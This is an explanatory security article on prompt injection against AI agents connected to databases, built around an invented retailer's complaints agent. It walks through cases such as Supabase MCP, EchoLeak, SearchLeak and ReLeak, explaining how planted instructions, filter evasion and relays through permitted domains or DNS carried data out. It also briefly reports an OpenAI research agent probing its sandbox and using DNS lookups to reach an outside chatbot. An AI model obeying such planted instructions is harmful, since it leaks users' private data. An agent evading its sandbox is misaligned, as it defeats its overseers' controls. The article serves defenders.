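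In another test, they replaced the policy with one that forbade signing, encoding, appending or sending the secret "in any form", and the disguised attacks failed in all 120 trials. A policy that listed specific forbidden actions without that phrase let 48.8% through. The model could follow a policy that plainly covered the action, so the original policy's wording was partly responsible. But the user had asked only for a summary, and the idea of sending anything came from the page. The researchers recorded only what the agent did, whereas Ye and colleagues found signs of the same confusion inside other models.

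The percentages are a poor guide to current products because OpenAI released gpt-4o in 2024 and has since replaced it several times, and the four open models are small and about as old. Rahman and Kim also tried four attacks on the ChatGPT product, and none of 48 valid trials leaked the secret. They could not tell whether a different model, a filter or stricter instructions had stopped the attacks. They looked only for leaks in ChatGPT's replies and connected no tools that could send data elsewhere. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's results show that newer models can resist plain attempts but still fail against reworked ones, although their attacker could revise each email after seeing the assistant's response.

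### Why parameterised queries have no equivalent

Parameterised queries protect a database because it parses the command before it handles the visitor's text. The program sends a command with a placeholder, such as a search for customers with a given surname, and supplies the surname separately. If a visitor enters a complete SQL command as the surname, the database only searches for a customer with that name.

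An older remedy, escaping, marks special characters in the visitor's text so that they can't end the surname early and begin a command. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, point out that this works because a well-defined parser processes SQL. Programmers can therefore find out exactly which characters are dangerous. English has no such list, because almost any sentence can serve as an instruction in the right setting. In Summers and colleagues' example, a merchant hides a command in a product description, and an agent asked to summarise the products reads it and deletes the table of users.

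David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model does not distinguish instructions from data as a database does. For the model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Role markers, training and filters are attempts to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it. David C therefore considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it encourages developers to expect a complete fix. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves, and David C fears that companies will repeat this mistake with AI.

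Even a perfect barrier would not suit the complaints agent, because a complaint has to affect what the agent does next, including which customer's order it looks up. A database, by contrast, only has to compare a surname with other surnames, and the surname never needs to affect which command runs.

IBM researchers have come fairly close to a parameterised query for language models. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that puts every instruction and every piece of data in its own labelled block. A separate block states which instruction to carry out and which data to use. Special tokens, which ordinary text cannot produce, mark the blocks. The team trained two small models on this format, and the training data included 130,000 examples in which the right response was to ignore a planted instruction.

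On a test with instructions planted in ordinary text, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.1% in the smaller model and from 96.3% to 0.02% in the larger one. With instructions in tool results, it fell from 99.2% to 5.6% in the smaller model and from 52.8% to 3.1% in the larger one. IBM's security team then attacked the models with a wider range of methods, and between 15% and 20% of the indirect attacks still worked. Shbita and colleagues call the protection "a learned behavior rather than an enforced guarantee". The labels reach the model as tokens, and the model can still fail to follow them, whereas a parameterised query prevents a database from running the supplied values as commands.

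Pant and colleagues try to prove that no model of the usual design can offer such a guarantee. They ask how well anyone could tell, from a model's internal numbers, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − *D*), where *D* measures how different the two sets of numbers are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The error rate can reach zero only if the sets never overlap. They do overlap when the model first converts the tokens, because retailers and attackers use the same words. For the later stages, where the model has taken the surrounding text into account, the result depends on a plausible but unproven assumption that the sets still overlap. The result also rules out only perfect protection, so a model that fails very rarely is still possible.

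They exempt systems that enforce the separation outside the shared calculation, for instance by having ordinary software decide whether to use a tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data inside a model as an open research problem, and says that solving it would probably not be enough. An agent that never followed instructions in a complaint might still copy false information from it into a tool call. The retailer's agent, for example, takes the address for its reply from the complaint, and the attacker chose that address.

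## Which kinds of access expose the database?

No model reliably ignores instructions in untrusted text, so what an attacker can steal depends on what data the agent can reach and where it can send that data. The retailer controls both and can limit them without predicting how an attacker will word a complaint.

### The complaints agent without one part of the trifecta

In June 2025 Willison defined the lethal trifecta as one agent having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally that could carry data to an attacker. Removing any one of the three should prevent the theft. The complaints agent has all three, so the retailer could try removing each in turn.

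If the retailer removes the lookup tool, the attacker can no longer reach the 200,000 customer records. But complaints contain personal details too, and if the agent works through the day's queue in one context, the attacker can still use a complaint to ask for what other customers wrote. The form also gives the attacker a convenient way to send phishing emails. If they enter someone else's email address, the agent's reply reaches that person as a genuine message from the retailer, with content the attacker has influenced.

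Removing the untrusted content is harder, because reading complaints is the agent's job. The retailer could have staff summarise the complaints and let the agent read only the summaries, but the lookup tool would still return names and addresses that customers had typed in. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes a stored attack like ForcedLeak. Text in a feedback or delivery-notes field makes the model send a phishing email to an employee's colleagues instead of summarising the results of that employee's query. Customer records are therefore both private data and untrusted content, and closing the complaint form would not fully remove either.

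The retailer's simplest option is to remove the reply tool and have staff send the answers. A hostile complaint could still make the agent fetch 50 records and copy them into the digest, but only staff read the digest. The software would have to show the digest as plain text, since images and links can also carry data out. The attacker could still plant false statements in the digest, such as a claim that a customer is owed a refund.

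Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. He wrote that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route out. Vendors can't do this for customers who combine tools themselves, which MCP makes easy. Sometimes a single connector is enough to leak private data. GitHub's official MCP connector could read public issues, which anyone can write. It could also open private code repositories and submit proposed changes in which an outsider could see the private material.

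A company can use ordinary software to check an agent's permissions for dangerous combinations before the agent starts work. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes an invented company where no agent may have permission both to read the database and to send external email or make web requests. If a task appears to need both, the software withholds the email or web permission. Checking each tool separately would miss these combinations, because a harmless source and a harmless destination can together form a leak, as *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) points out. The retailer's own table of limits has this weakness.

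### Meta's Rule of Two

A broader design rule, based partly on the trifecta, appeared on 31 October in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

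If a task needs all three and the agent can't restart with a fresh context, Meta calls for human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check on them.

Property A matches Willison's untrusted content, but B and C are broader than his other two properties. B also covers sensitive systems, such as the servers a company runs its business on. C also covers any change the agent can make, even if no data leaves.

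The wider C matters because an attack can do harm without stealing data. For TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, Trend Micro researchers built an agent that read support tickets and set their priority in a database. A malicious ticket made the agent encrypt every email address in the customer table with a password the attacker chose. Customers could no longer log in or reset their passwords, and the attacker could demand a ransom. The agent needed no way to communicate externally, so it would have passed a check for Willison's trifecta. It would have failed Meta's rule because it read strangers' tickets, had access to customer data and could change that data.

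Meta applied the rule to an imaginary email assistant, and its three solutions transfer fairly directly to the retailer. With B and C, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, which would leave a complaints agent with almost nothing to read. With A and C, it has no access to private data, so the retailer would give up the lookup tool. With A and B, it can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This last option would let the retailer keep nearly everything, but an employee would have to approve up to 500 replies a day.

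An agent can also change pairs during a session. The agent in Meta's example starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The order matters because if the complaints agent looked up a record first and regained its reply tool afterwards, the record would still be in its context when it wrote the reply.

According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a summary of the post, Meta's diagram labelled all three pairs "Safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to that label for untrusted input combined with the power to change things, because this pair can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent could cancel orders even if it couldn't read customer details. Willison added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. One of the rule's authors agreed that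 the label was wrong, and Meta changed the diagram.

Combining untrusted input with private data can also cause harm, since it was enough to produce the phishing message in the Bunq demonstration. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the problems the rule does not address. It also warns that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading it, and says that the rule supplements older security principles such as least privilege. The rule works well as a minimum standard, but it doesn't specify how much of the database the retailer should let an agent with property B see, which mattered most in the best-known database case.

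### A support ticket in Supabase

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases, and its MCP connector lets an AI assistant run SQL on a customer's database. In mid-2025 General Analysis, a security company developing protections for MCP users, showed how a support ticket could make such an assistant leak secrets. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison called this another case of the lethal trifecta, with all three parts in one connector.

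The demonstration used an invented company whose customers file support tickets through a public form. The database had row-level security, a set of rules that decide which rows each account may read or change. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* lists the accounts:

| Who used it | Account | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, including the attacker | `anon` | Create their own tickets and messages |
| Support staff | `support` | Read and answer tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
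| A developer's AI assistant | `service_role` | Run any SQL on any table, exempt from row-level security |

The assistant was part of Cursor, a program for writing code. The attacker filed a ticket containing instructions addressed to the assistant. Nothing happened until a developer asked Cursor to show the latest open ticket. The assistant then fetched the ticket's messages through the connector, which brought the attacker's instructions into its context.

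The assistant then ran two more queries. One read all of `integration_tokens`, a private table of secret access tokens, and the other added the contents to the ticket as a new message. The attacker reloaded the ticket's page and read the tokens. The assistant didn't need email or web access to leak them, because it could write to a database record that the attacker was allowed to see.

The database enforced its rules correctly. The assistant's account had permission to read the tokens, although the attacker's did not. If the assistant had used the `support` account, its query for the tokens would have failed, but the attacker might still have obtained other customers' tickets, since support staff can read those and write replies.

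### Supabase's reply and the argument over the credential

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, published on 16 September 2025, acknowledges that anyone who connects an agent to live data without further safeguards risks a leak. Its author at first disputed how General Analysis had set up the connector, but then accepted that many people who build software by instructing an AI work directly on their live databases and have no security team to stop them.

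Supabase had already wrapped query results in a warning telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, tested this on weaker models and experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it, and Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough". It mainly advised developers never to connect an agent to production data (the live data of a running business), and to use test databases or anonymised copies instead.

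Supabase disputed two points. It wrote that no customer had reported a leak through the connector, and that the connector did not bypass row-level security, which remained "fully enforced". On the second point, Supabase and General Analysis are describing the same arrangement. Supabase adds that a connector may run with higher privileges, "as was this case". The rules applied to every account they covered, but `service_role` is exempt from them by design.

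Pomerium blames the `service_role` key, which it argues nobody should give to a model. It recommends short-lived credentials that can only read tables without sensitive data. This advice is sound and would have protected the tokens. Pomerium, which sells central gateways between agents and databases, also calls such a gateway "the only viable architectural choice". But a restricted database account would have blocked the query for the tokens even without a gateway.

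The developer's choice of key was only partly to blame, because the connector offered few ways to grant narrower access. When Supabase (2025) launched a hosted version on 3 October, users had to grant an assistant either every permission or none. Supabase promised permissions that users could switch on individually, but its 2026 documentation still listed these as a future feature for applications that developers register by hand.

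Users can also restrict the connector with a read-only mode, a setting that confines it to one project, and the option to switch off groups of tools. Supabase recommends the first two by default, and its setup page fills them in. If a user enters only the connector's basic web address, the connector can reach every project in the account, and all groups of tools except storage are on. The Supabase documentation now describes an attack almost identical to the one General Analysis demonstrated, and advises users to review each tool call before approving it.

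Read-only mode would have stopped the stolen tokens from appearing in the ticket. Willison thought it removed one part of the trifecta but still saw an enormous risk, and Supabase also called prompt injection the main concern even in that mode. The assistant can still read the private table, and it may have other tools, such as a web browser, that could send the contents elsewhere.

### A read-only connector that could write

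Read-only access also has to be enforced. Trend Micro's researchers tested this with a PostgreSQL connector built from source code by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The connector was supposed to let a model inspect a database without changing anything. It had more than 100,000 downloads on Docker Hub, a site for distributing ready-to-run software.

In one simulation, a software company's agent read support tickets and answered them in a comments table that customers could see. Another table in the same database held authentication tokens and keys, which the agent's account could read but customers' accounts could not. A hostile ticket, worded like an internal procedure, contained instructions to look up the tokens and add them to the comments. The agent did so in two tool calls, although the connector should have blocked the second.

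The connector had an ordinary software bug, which Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) had already explained. Before running a query, the connector opened a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of commands that the database handles as a unit, and PostgreSQL blocks any change inside a read-only one. But the connector accepted several commands in one query. If the first command closed the transaction, the rest ran outside it, with whatever rights the account had.

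Datadog's fix makes the connector accept only one command at a time and discard the database connection after each call. Datadog also recommends using an account without write permission, so that PostgreSQL rejects changes even if the connector fails to block them. Supabase's read-only mode works this way. Datadog found that an attacker could still do harm through such an account, for example by changing a time limit so that other users' queries failed, so it advised fixing the code as well.

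The faulty version remained available for months after its source code was fixed. A researcher reported the bug in November 2024, eight days after the connector's release, and Datadog reported it independently in April 2025. Anthropic fixed the source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but the packages that people downloaded remained unpatched. In August, users were still downloading one of them about 21,000 times a week. Trend Micro reported the Docker version on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the finding two days later and then removed the package.

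Fixing the bug would have stopped this particular attack, but the ticket-sorting agent could still have read every authentication token. The agent also had to publish answers where customers could see them, so a real company would need to give it write access there. An attacker could then use that access to publish the tokens without a software bug.

Another of Trend Micro's tests produced the same kind of leak without such a bug. The researchers built a system like those banks use to check customers' identities. A customer uploads a passport, software converts the image to text, and an agent copies the details into a database. A confirmation page then shows the customer the stored details to confirm. Text hidden in one passport image made the agent copy other customers' passport details into a field of the attacker's own record, and the confirmation page displayed them.

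The agent could read and write the entire database, while the customer could only upload a document and see one record. TrendAI calls this privilege gap, rather than the prompt injection, the root cause. That probably overstates it a little, since the leak needed both, but the gap is the part a company can close with ordinary database permissions. The researchers built the agents and chose their permissions in both tests, so the results show what such setups allow but don't measure how many companies use them.

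### Recurring faults and their remedies

The same few mistakes appear in most of these cases:

| Fault | Where it appeared | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One powerful account serves every request | Supabase, the passport system | Limit each request to the rights of the person it concerns |
| The model writes its own SQL | Supabase, the PostgreSQL connector | Offer a few fixed queries with blanks for the values |
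| Anyone can trigger the agent | The copy of McKinsey's agent | Accept only known senders where the job permits it |
| One context both reads strangers' text and acts | All of them | Separate reading from acting |
| Tools stay connected in case they prove useful | Supabase's default tool groups | Connect only what the task needs |

Most of the remedies apply the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder formulated in 1975 and which holds that a program should have only the authority its task requires. Companies already do this for employees, and *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of agents in healthcare, recommends giving agents the same kind of explicit permissions. It adds that developers who divide a job between agents have to decide, for each part, whether a model needs to see sensitive data at all. Restricting who can trigger an agent works better for an internal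 assistant than for a complaints agent, which has to accept messages from strangers.

Free-form SQL is the hardest of these to give up because it lets an agent answer questions that nobody anticipated, but it also lets an attacker ask such questions. Park built a test agent that turned users' questions into SQL, with a prompt that told the model which tables were off limits. Park got it to reveal employee records by supplying invented examples in which the forbidden tables belonged to the current user. The database would have run any query the model wrote, so the tables were protected only as long as the model followed the prompt. With a fixed, parameterised query, the model could supply only a value such as an order number.

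The remedy for the powerful account resembles the one Hardy proposed for the confused deputy. Each complaint would give the model permission to see only one customer's record. The model might still follow the attacker's instructions, but it would have no permission to access anyone else's data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential doesn't determine which actions an agent may take, and that a company has to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

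Row-level security can enforce this inside the database. The retailer would add a rule that a row is visible only if its customer number matches the number attached to the current request. If the agent then searched for every customer in a large town, PostgreSQL would return at most the complainant's row.

The retailer's ordinary software has to attach the customer number, because an attacker could persuade the model to supply a different one. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design in which the platform takes the same precaution by attaching the agent's identity to each tool call, separately from anything the model writes. The rules for that agent can narrow the data owner's policy but never widen it. Free-form SQL can defeat the precaution if the database reads the customer number from a connection setting, because an agent that can run any command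 may be able to change that setting, much as Datadog's test changed the time limit.

### How many records can one complaint reach?

The complaints agent currently uses one service account for every lookup, so all 200,000 records are within reach of one persistent attacker.

If the retailer limits each lookup to the customer whose email address is on the complaint, an attacker can read only their own record, and only if they are a customer. If they enter another customer's address, the software will open that customer's record, but the agent will send its reply to that customer rather than to the attacker.

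This calculation assumes that the agent forgets each complaint before it opens the next. If it handles the day's 500 complaints in one context, the records it has already looked up stay there, and a hostile complaint near the end of the queue could ask for those. Database permissions can't prevent this, because the agent obtained each record legitimately. PromptArmor's attack on the sales workflow succeeded in the same way. With one record per complaint, the possibilities are:

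| Access | Most records one complaint can reach | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | 200,000 | 100% |
| Complainant's record only, one context for the day | 500 | 0.25% |
| Complainant's record only, new context for each complaint | 1 | 0.0005% |

Limiting the account reduces the exposure by a factor of 400, and starting a new context for each complaint reduces it by another factor of 500. Neither change requires the model to recognise an attack. The agent can still write the daily digest if each context passes on a short summary without customer details, though a hostile complaint could distort its own summary.

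Under the tighter limit, a customer who writes from an unfamiliar address would no longer get an automatic answer. If 5% of complaints came from unfamiliar addresses, staff would have to match 25 a day by hand.

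## How does the data leave the organisation?

An attacker who can reach only one record through a complaint still needs a way to get that record out. Most agents have several exit channels that nobody added on purpose, because browsers, mail programs and chat services automatically contact outside servers when they display text. The retailer would probably overlook these and name the reply tool as its agent's only exit channel.

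Many of these channels, including the one used in ForcedLeak, carry the data inside a web address. As soon as any program requests that address, the attacker can read the data in their server's log, even if the server sends nothing back.

### Seven exit channels

The channels differ in what triggers them and which component contacts outside systems. These differences determine where controls must be placed. The sandbox in the last row is an isolated environment where an agent can run code.

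| Exit channel | Trigger | What contacts the outside | Control that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The agent calls an email or chat tool | The company's mail or chat server | Fixed recipients, or a person's approval |
| Visible record | The agent writes to a record that outsiders can open | Nothing; the attacker opens the record | No write access to public fields |
| Image or preview | Software displays or processes the agent's output | The reader's browser, or a server that builds previews | Plain-text display, or a list of permitted domains |
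| Link | A person clicks | That person's browser | No external links in the output |
| DNS lookup | Any program looks up a domain name | The DNS server that handles the lookup | Lookups for approved names only |
| Search or fetch tool | The agent calls the tool | The tool's server, often the AI provider's | No addresses that the model composed |
| Code in a sandbox | The agent runs a program | The sandbox | No network access, including lookups |

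The Supabase assistant wrote the stolen tokens into the attacker's ticket, which the attacker could read. A firewall that blocked suspicious outgoing requests would not have stopped the leak, because the tokens left in an ordinary web page that a customer had requested.

An attack can also combine two channels, such as email and image loading. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email its own user without approval. The email could include an image from an outside server, and opening the message sent data to that server. The data could include links that let anyone download the user's files without logging in. Restricting an agent to emailing staff is therefore safe only if their mail program doesn't load outside images.

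DNS lookups are easy to overlook because the program that makes the lookup never contacts the attacker directly. Whoever owns a domain controls the server that answers lookups for names within it. If a program in a sandbox looks up a name that consists of stolen data followed by the attacker's domain, the sandbox's DNS server passes the query along until it reaches the attacker's server. SalesBleed used this route to get customer data out of Salesforce.

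*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) lists other cases of sandboxes that could reach the outside through DNS. Check Point Research found that data could leave ChatGPT's code sandbox this way, although the documentation said the sandbox could not make outbound requests. Unit 42, another research team, found the same weakness in a code sandbox that Amazon's cloud division advertised as having no external network access. Amazon then steered customers towards a configuration with a DNS firewall. In the third case, which involved no attacker, an OpenAI research agent in training probed its sandbox, found that DNS lookups still worked, and used them to consult an outside chatbot. Data can therefore leave a sandbox that blocks all other traffic if the sandbox can still look up public names.

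When an agent uses a fetch tool, the request often comes from the AI provider's computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. A crafted email made the feature search the inbox and visit a web address that contained what it found. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in every repeated test. Because OpenAI's servers made the request, monitoring on the user's computer or the company's network could miss it.

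### How much data fits through each channel?

A rough estimate of how much data each channel can carry helps a defender decide which ones to worry about. Suppose a customer record takes 100 bytes, an email carries 10,000 bytes of text, and software accepts web addresses of up to 2,000 characters. A DNS name can have at most 253 characters. Because DNS allows only a few different characters, the attacker has to encode the data, and a 100-byte record then takes up about 160 characters. One DNS lookup can therefore carry only one record.

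| One use of the channel | Records carried | Uses needed for 200,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 100 | 2,000 |
| Web address | 20 | 10,000 |
| DNS lookup | 1 | 200,000 |

These figures are approximate. Mail systems accept much longer messages, and spaces and accented letters take up extra characters in a web address. In the retailer's case, the limit of 50 records per search would restrict how much data could leave before the size of the email did.

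A company could plausibly notice 200,000 DNS lookups of strange names, but an attacker may need only one to steal a small secret. A six-digit login code fits easily into a lookup, as do many of the passwords and access keys that would let an attacker log in and copy the database by ordinary means.

An attacker can also split data over several requests to avoid detection. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built a test agent that automatically fetched the title and description of any web page a user mentioned. Instructions in that text told the agent to send a secret from its context to the researchers' server. The attack worked in about 89% of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful ones a check of the agent's final answer found nothing wrong. When the researchers split the secret over several requests, their measure of leakage in a single request fell by 73%, and simple filters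 on outgoing data missed the leak.

The experiment used one small model with almost no instructions and a secret in plain view, so its success rate is weak evidence about commercial products. The comparison between defences is more useful. Changing the prompt helped little, while limiting which domains the agent could contact, and checking where redirects led, worked considerably better.

Filters that look for sensitive content also have a more basic weakness, because a sender can hide data inside a message that looks harmless and goes to a permitted destination. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) lists ways to do this, such as using invisible characters, the order of items in a list, the choice of words or tiny changes to the pixels of an image. A filter that searches for phone numbers will not detect a number hidden in any of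 these ways.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how hard it is to block every route by which data can leave a large product. It answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat history. Only employees can use it, but the email it reads can come from anyone.

Aim Labs, a security company's research team, told Microsoft in January 2025 that one email could make Copilot leak confidential data. It named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the email got past Microsoft's protections.

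Copilot first had to find the email. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for related passages and adds them to its context. Aim Labs therefore sent one long email with sections on many common office subjects, such as staff leave, and repeated the same instructions in each. An ordinary question on any of these subjects could bring a section into the context, even if the victim had never opened the email.

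Microsoft ran a classifier to detect injected instructions. The researchers worded their instructions as though they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier did not flag them.

The next protection was a Microsoft filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers, but missed a less common one. The filter had the same gap for images, which were more useful to the researchers because a browser loads them without a click.

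The browser also had a content security policy, a list of domains from which it could load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft services were. One of them, part of the Teams chat service, would fetch any web address sent to it. The browser requested an image from Teams, and the Teams server contacted the attacker's server, passing on the stolen data. Aim Labs had found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it required the victim to accept an invitation first.

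Finally, Copilot normally cites the material it has used, which might have led the employee to the email. The instructions told it not to cite the email.

Willison (2025) described the Teams address as an open redirect, a page that sends the browser to any address specified in the link. According to Ravia, however, the Teams server made the request itself. The difference matters for defence because a browser can refuse a redirect to an unlisted domain but cannot control what a server does after receiving a permitted request.

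Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Labs published the details in June 2025, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommended measures including stricter content security policies and access rules that take account of where text came from.

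### SearchLeak

A year later, Varonis, which sells data security software, got data out of the same product with one click. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to Copilot's search page, which accepts a question as part of its web address. Copilot treated that text as instructions, so an attacker could put commands in the link and send it to an employee, who only had to click it. Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, tools that check for suspicious links had no basis for flagging it.

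After the click, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included an email's subject line. Subject lines often contain login codes. Microsoft's protection converted any HTML in the answer to harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image.

The request got past the content security policy because the image's address pointed to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the policy's list of allowed sites. When someone searches Bing using an image's address, Bing's server fetches the image. The attacker supplied an address on their own server, and Bing's request delivered the email title to it.

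According to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published its findings on 15 June. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability listing, gives a score of 7.5, records no exploitation and says that the attack needs no user interaction. In Varonis's account, however, the victim has to click.

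Varonis concluded that software has to sanitise output as it is displayed, because doing so afterwards is too late. It also concluded that any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied URLs could let data out.

### ReLeak

The Aim Labs team, by then part of Cato Networks and renamed Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026 in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). As in EchoLeak, the attacker sent an email that nobody had to open, and an employee's routine question brought it into Copilot's context. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's defences against prompt injection stopped none of the three.

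Each attack used a different way out:

- Images (CVE-2026-124115). Copilot put data in the address of an image, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server. The route resembled SearchLeak's but needed no click.
- Generated files (CVE-2026-124132). Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with a link that contained the data. Microsoft's servers process stored files in the background, and in doing so they sent the data out.
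- Code (CVE-2026-78501). Copilot can run programs in a sandbox. The researchers got round its network restrictions, and a program sent the data directly to an outside server.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that, in tests of the second route, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the file. An employee watching Copilot's answers would have seen no sign of it. Antipov adds that Microsoft had promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave such sandboxes. Cato's researchers found the weaknesses using AI agents, which wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

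Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November, all on its own servers. Customers didn't need to install anything, but they had no practical way to check what had changed. Cato knew of no real attacks.

The image route is the most troubling of the three. Microsoft patched SearchLeak in early June, but by 20 August Cato had reported another way to use Bing as a relay. Microsoft took 12 to 16 weeks to close that one.

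| Attack | What the victim did | Restriction on output that failed | What contacted the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked a question | Link filter and list of image domains | Teams server |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Late clean-up and list of image domains | Bing server |
| ReLeak, images | Asked a question | Limits on where images could send data | Bing server |
| ReLeak, files | Asked a question | None that covered background processing | Microsoft's file servers |
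| ReLeak, code | Asked a question | Sandbox's network block | Copilot's code sandbox |

In all five attacks, the final request came from Microsoft's infrastructure, so a customer's own firewall could not have detected or blocked it. A company that uses a hosted assistant therefore depends on the vendor to close most of the routes by which data can leave.

Other researchers have escaped from Microsoft's sandboxes. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) used a malicious document to open a lasting connection to a victim's Copilot session. The attacker could then send new prompts based on the earlier answers, so the document didn't have to specify what to steal. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes an attack that began with a malicious add-on and opened a similar two-way connection from Copilot Cowork.

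Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security, but the record supports its claim on one point. Microsoft closed individual routes for data to leave, while the product gained new abilities, such as writing files and running code, that opened more routes.

### Why lists of trusted addresses fail

Ordinary code enforces a list of permitted domains, so the usual weakness is what the listed sites can do.

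Some allowed sites relay requests, as Teams and Bing did. Others accept data from anyone and store it where the attacker can read it. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from the domain that hosts Google Forms. Willison describes a hostile email that made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's form. Superhuman fixed this quickly. The default list in Google's programming tool Antigravity included a site that exists to record incoming requests. Google had already described data theft through the tool's browser as a known issue it was working to fix.

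Data can leave through the vendor's own domain if the agent is allowed to reach it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork limited outgoing traffic to a short list of domains that included Anthropic's API, where customers can upload files. PromptArmor hid instructions that made the agent upload the user's files there with the attacker's API key, which put them in the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the same route out of another Claude sandbox and suggests letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A list of allowed domains can't enforce that restriction because both accounts use the same address.

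A listed domain can also change owners. ForcedLeak worked because a domain on Salesforce's list had lapsed and the researchers bought it. A list that was correct when written can become unsafe, so a company has to keep checking that it still controls or trusts every entry.

Redirects bypass any check that covers only the first address. A program requests a page on a permitted site, the site responds with a different address, and the program follows it. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack on Claude that combined an open redirect on claude.com with the same file-upload route. Checking every address in the chain prevents this, but it doesn't stop relays, because a relay leaves no second address to check.

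A shorter list of allowed domains is safer. The list in EchoLeak had more than 30 entries, many of which covered every subdomain of a large service. Few companies would know how all of those services handle a URL supplied by an outsider.

### Claude's web-fetch tool

Anthropic tried to avoid some of these problems by restricting Claude's access by individual address rather than by site. Claude's fetch tool would open an address only if the user had typed it or a web search had returned it. If an attacker told Claude to add private data to the end of an address, the result would be a new address, which ordinary code would block. Willison (2026) had been impressed by this design.

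As an exception to the rule, Claude could also open links that appeared on pages it had already fetched. Anthropic had mentioned this in its developer documentation since September 2025 and warned of some remaining risk.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed how to exploit the exception with a website for an invented coffee shop. The site showed Claude a page with one link for each letter of the alphabet and a pretext for spelling out the user's name. Claude followed the link for the first letter, which led to another page of links, and so on. Each address was permitted because it was already on the page. The server's log recorded the links Claude chose, which together spelled out the name. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer, which Claude had remembered from earlier conversations.

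At one letter per request, a 100-byte record would take about 100 requests and the retailer's whole database about 20 million. The method is useless for bulk theft but adequate for stealing a name or a password. dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie* that the tool could only read web pages, not submit anything to them. It could still leak data because the choice of which pages to read carried the information.

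Anthropic confirmed the flaw but paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. It removed the tool's ability to follow links on fetched pages. This closed the route Paul had used but made the tool less useful for web research, which relies heavily on following links.

### Is it enough to close the exits?

Willison considers the exit channel generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. An agent with no exit channel cannot send data to an attacker even when the model follows the attacker's instructions, so removing the channel is more dependable than trying to recognise every hostile text.

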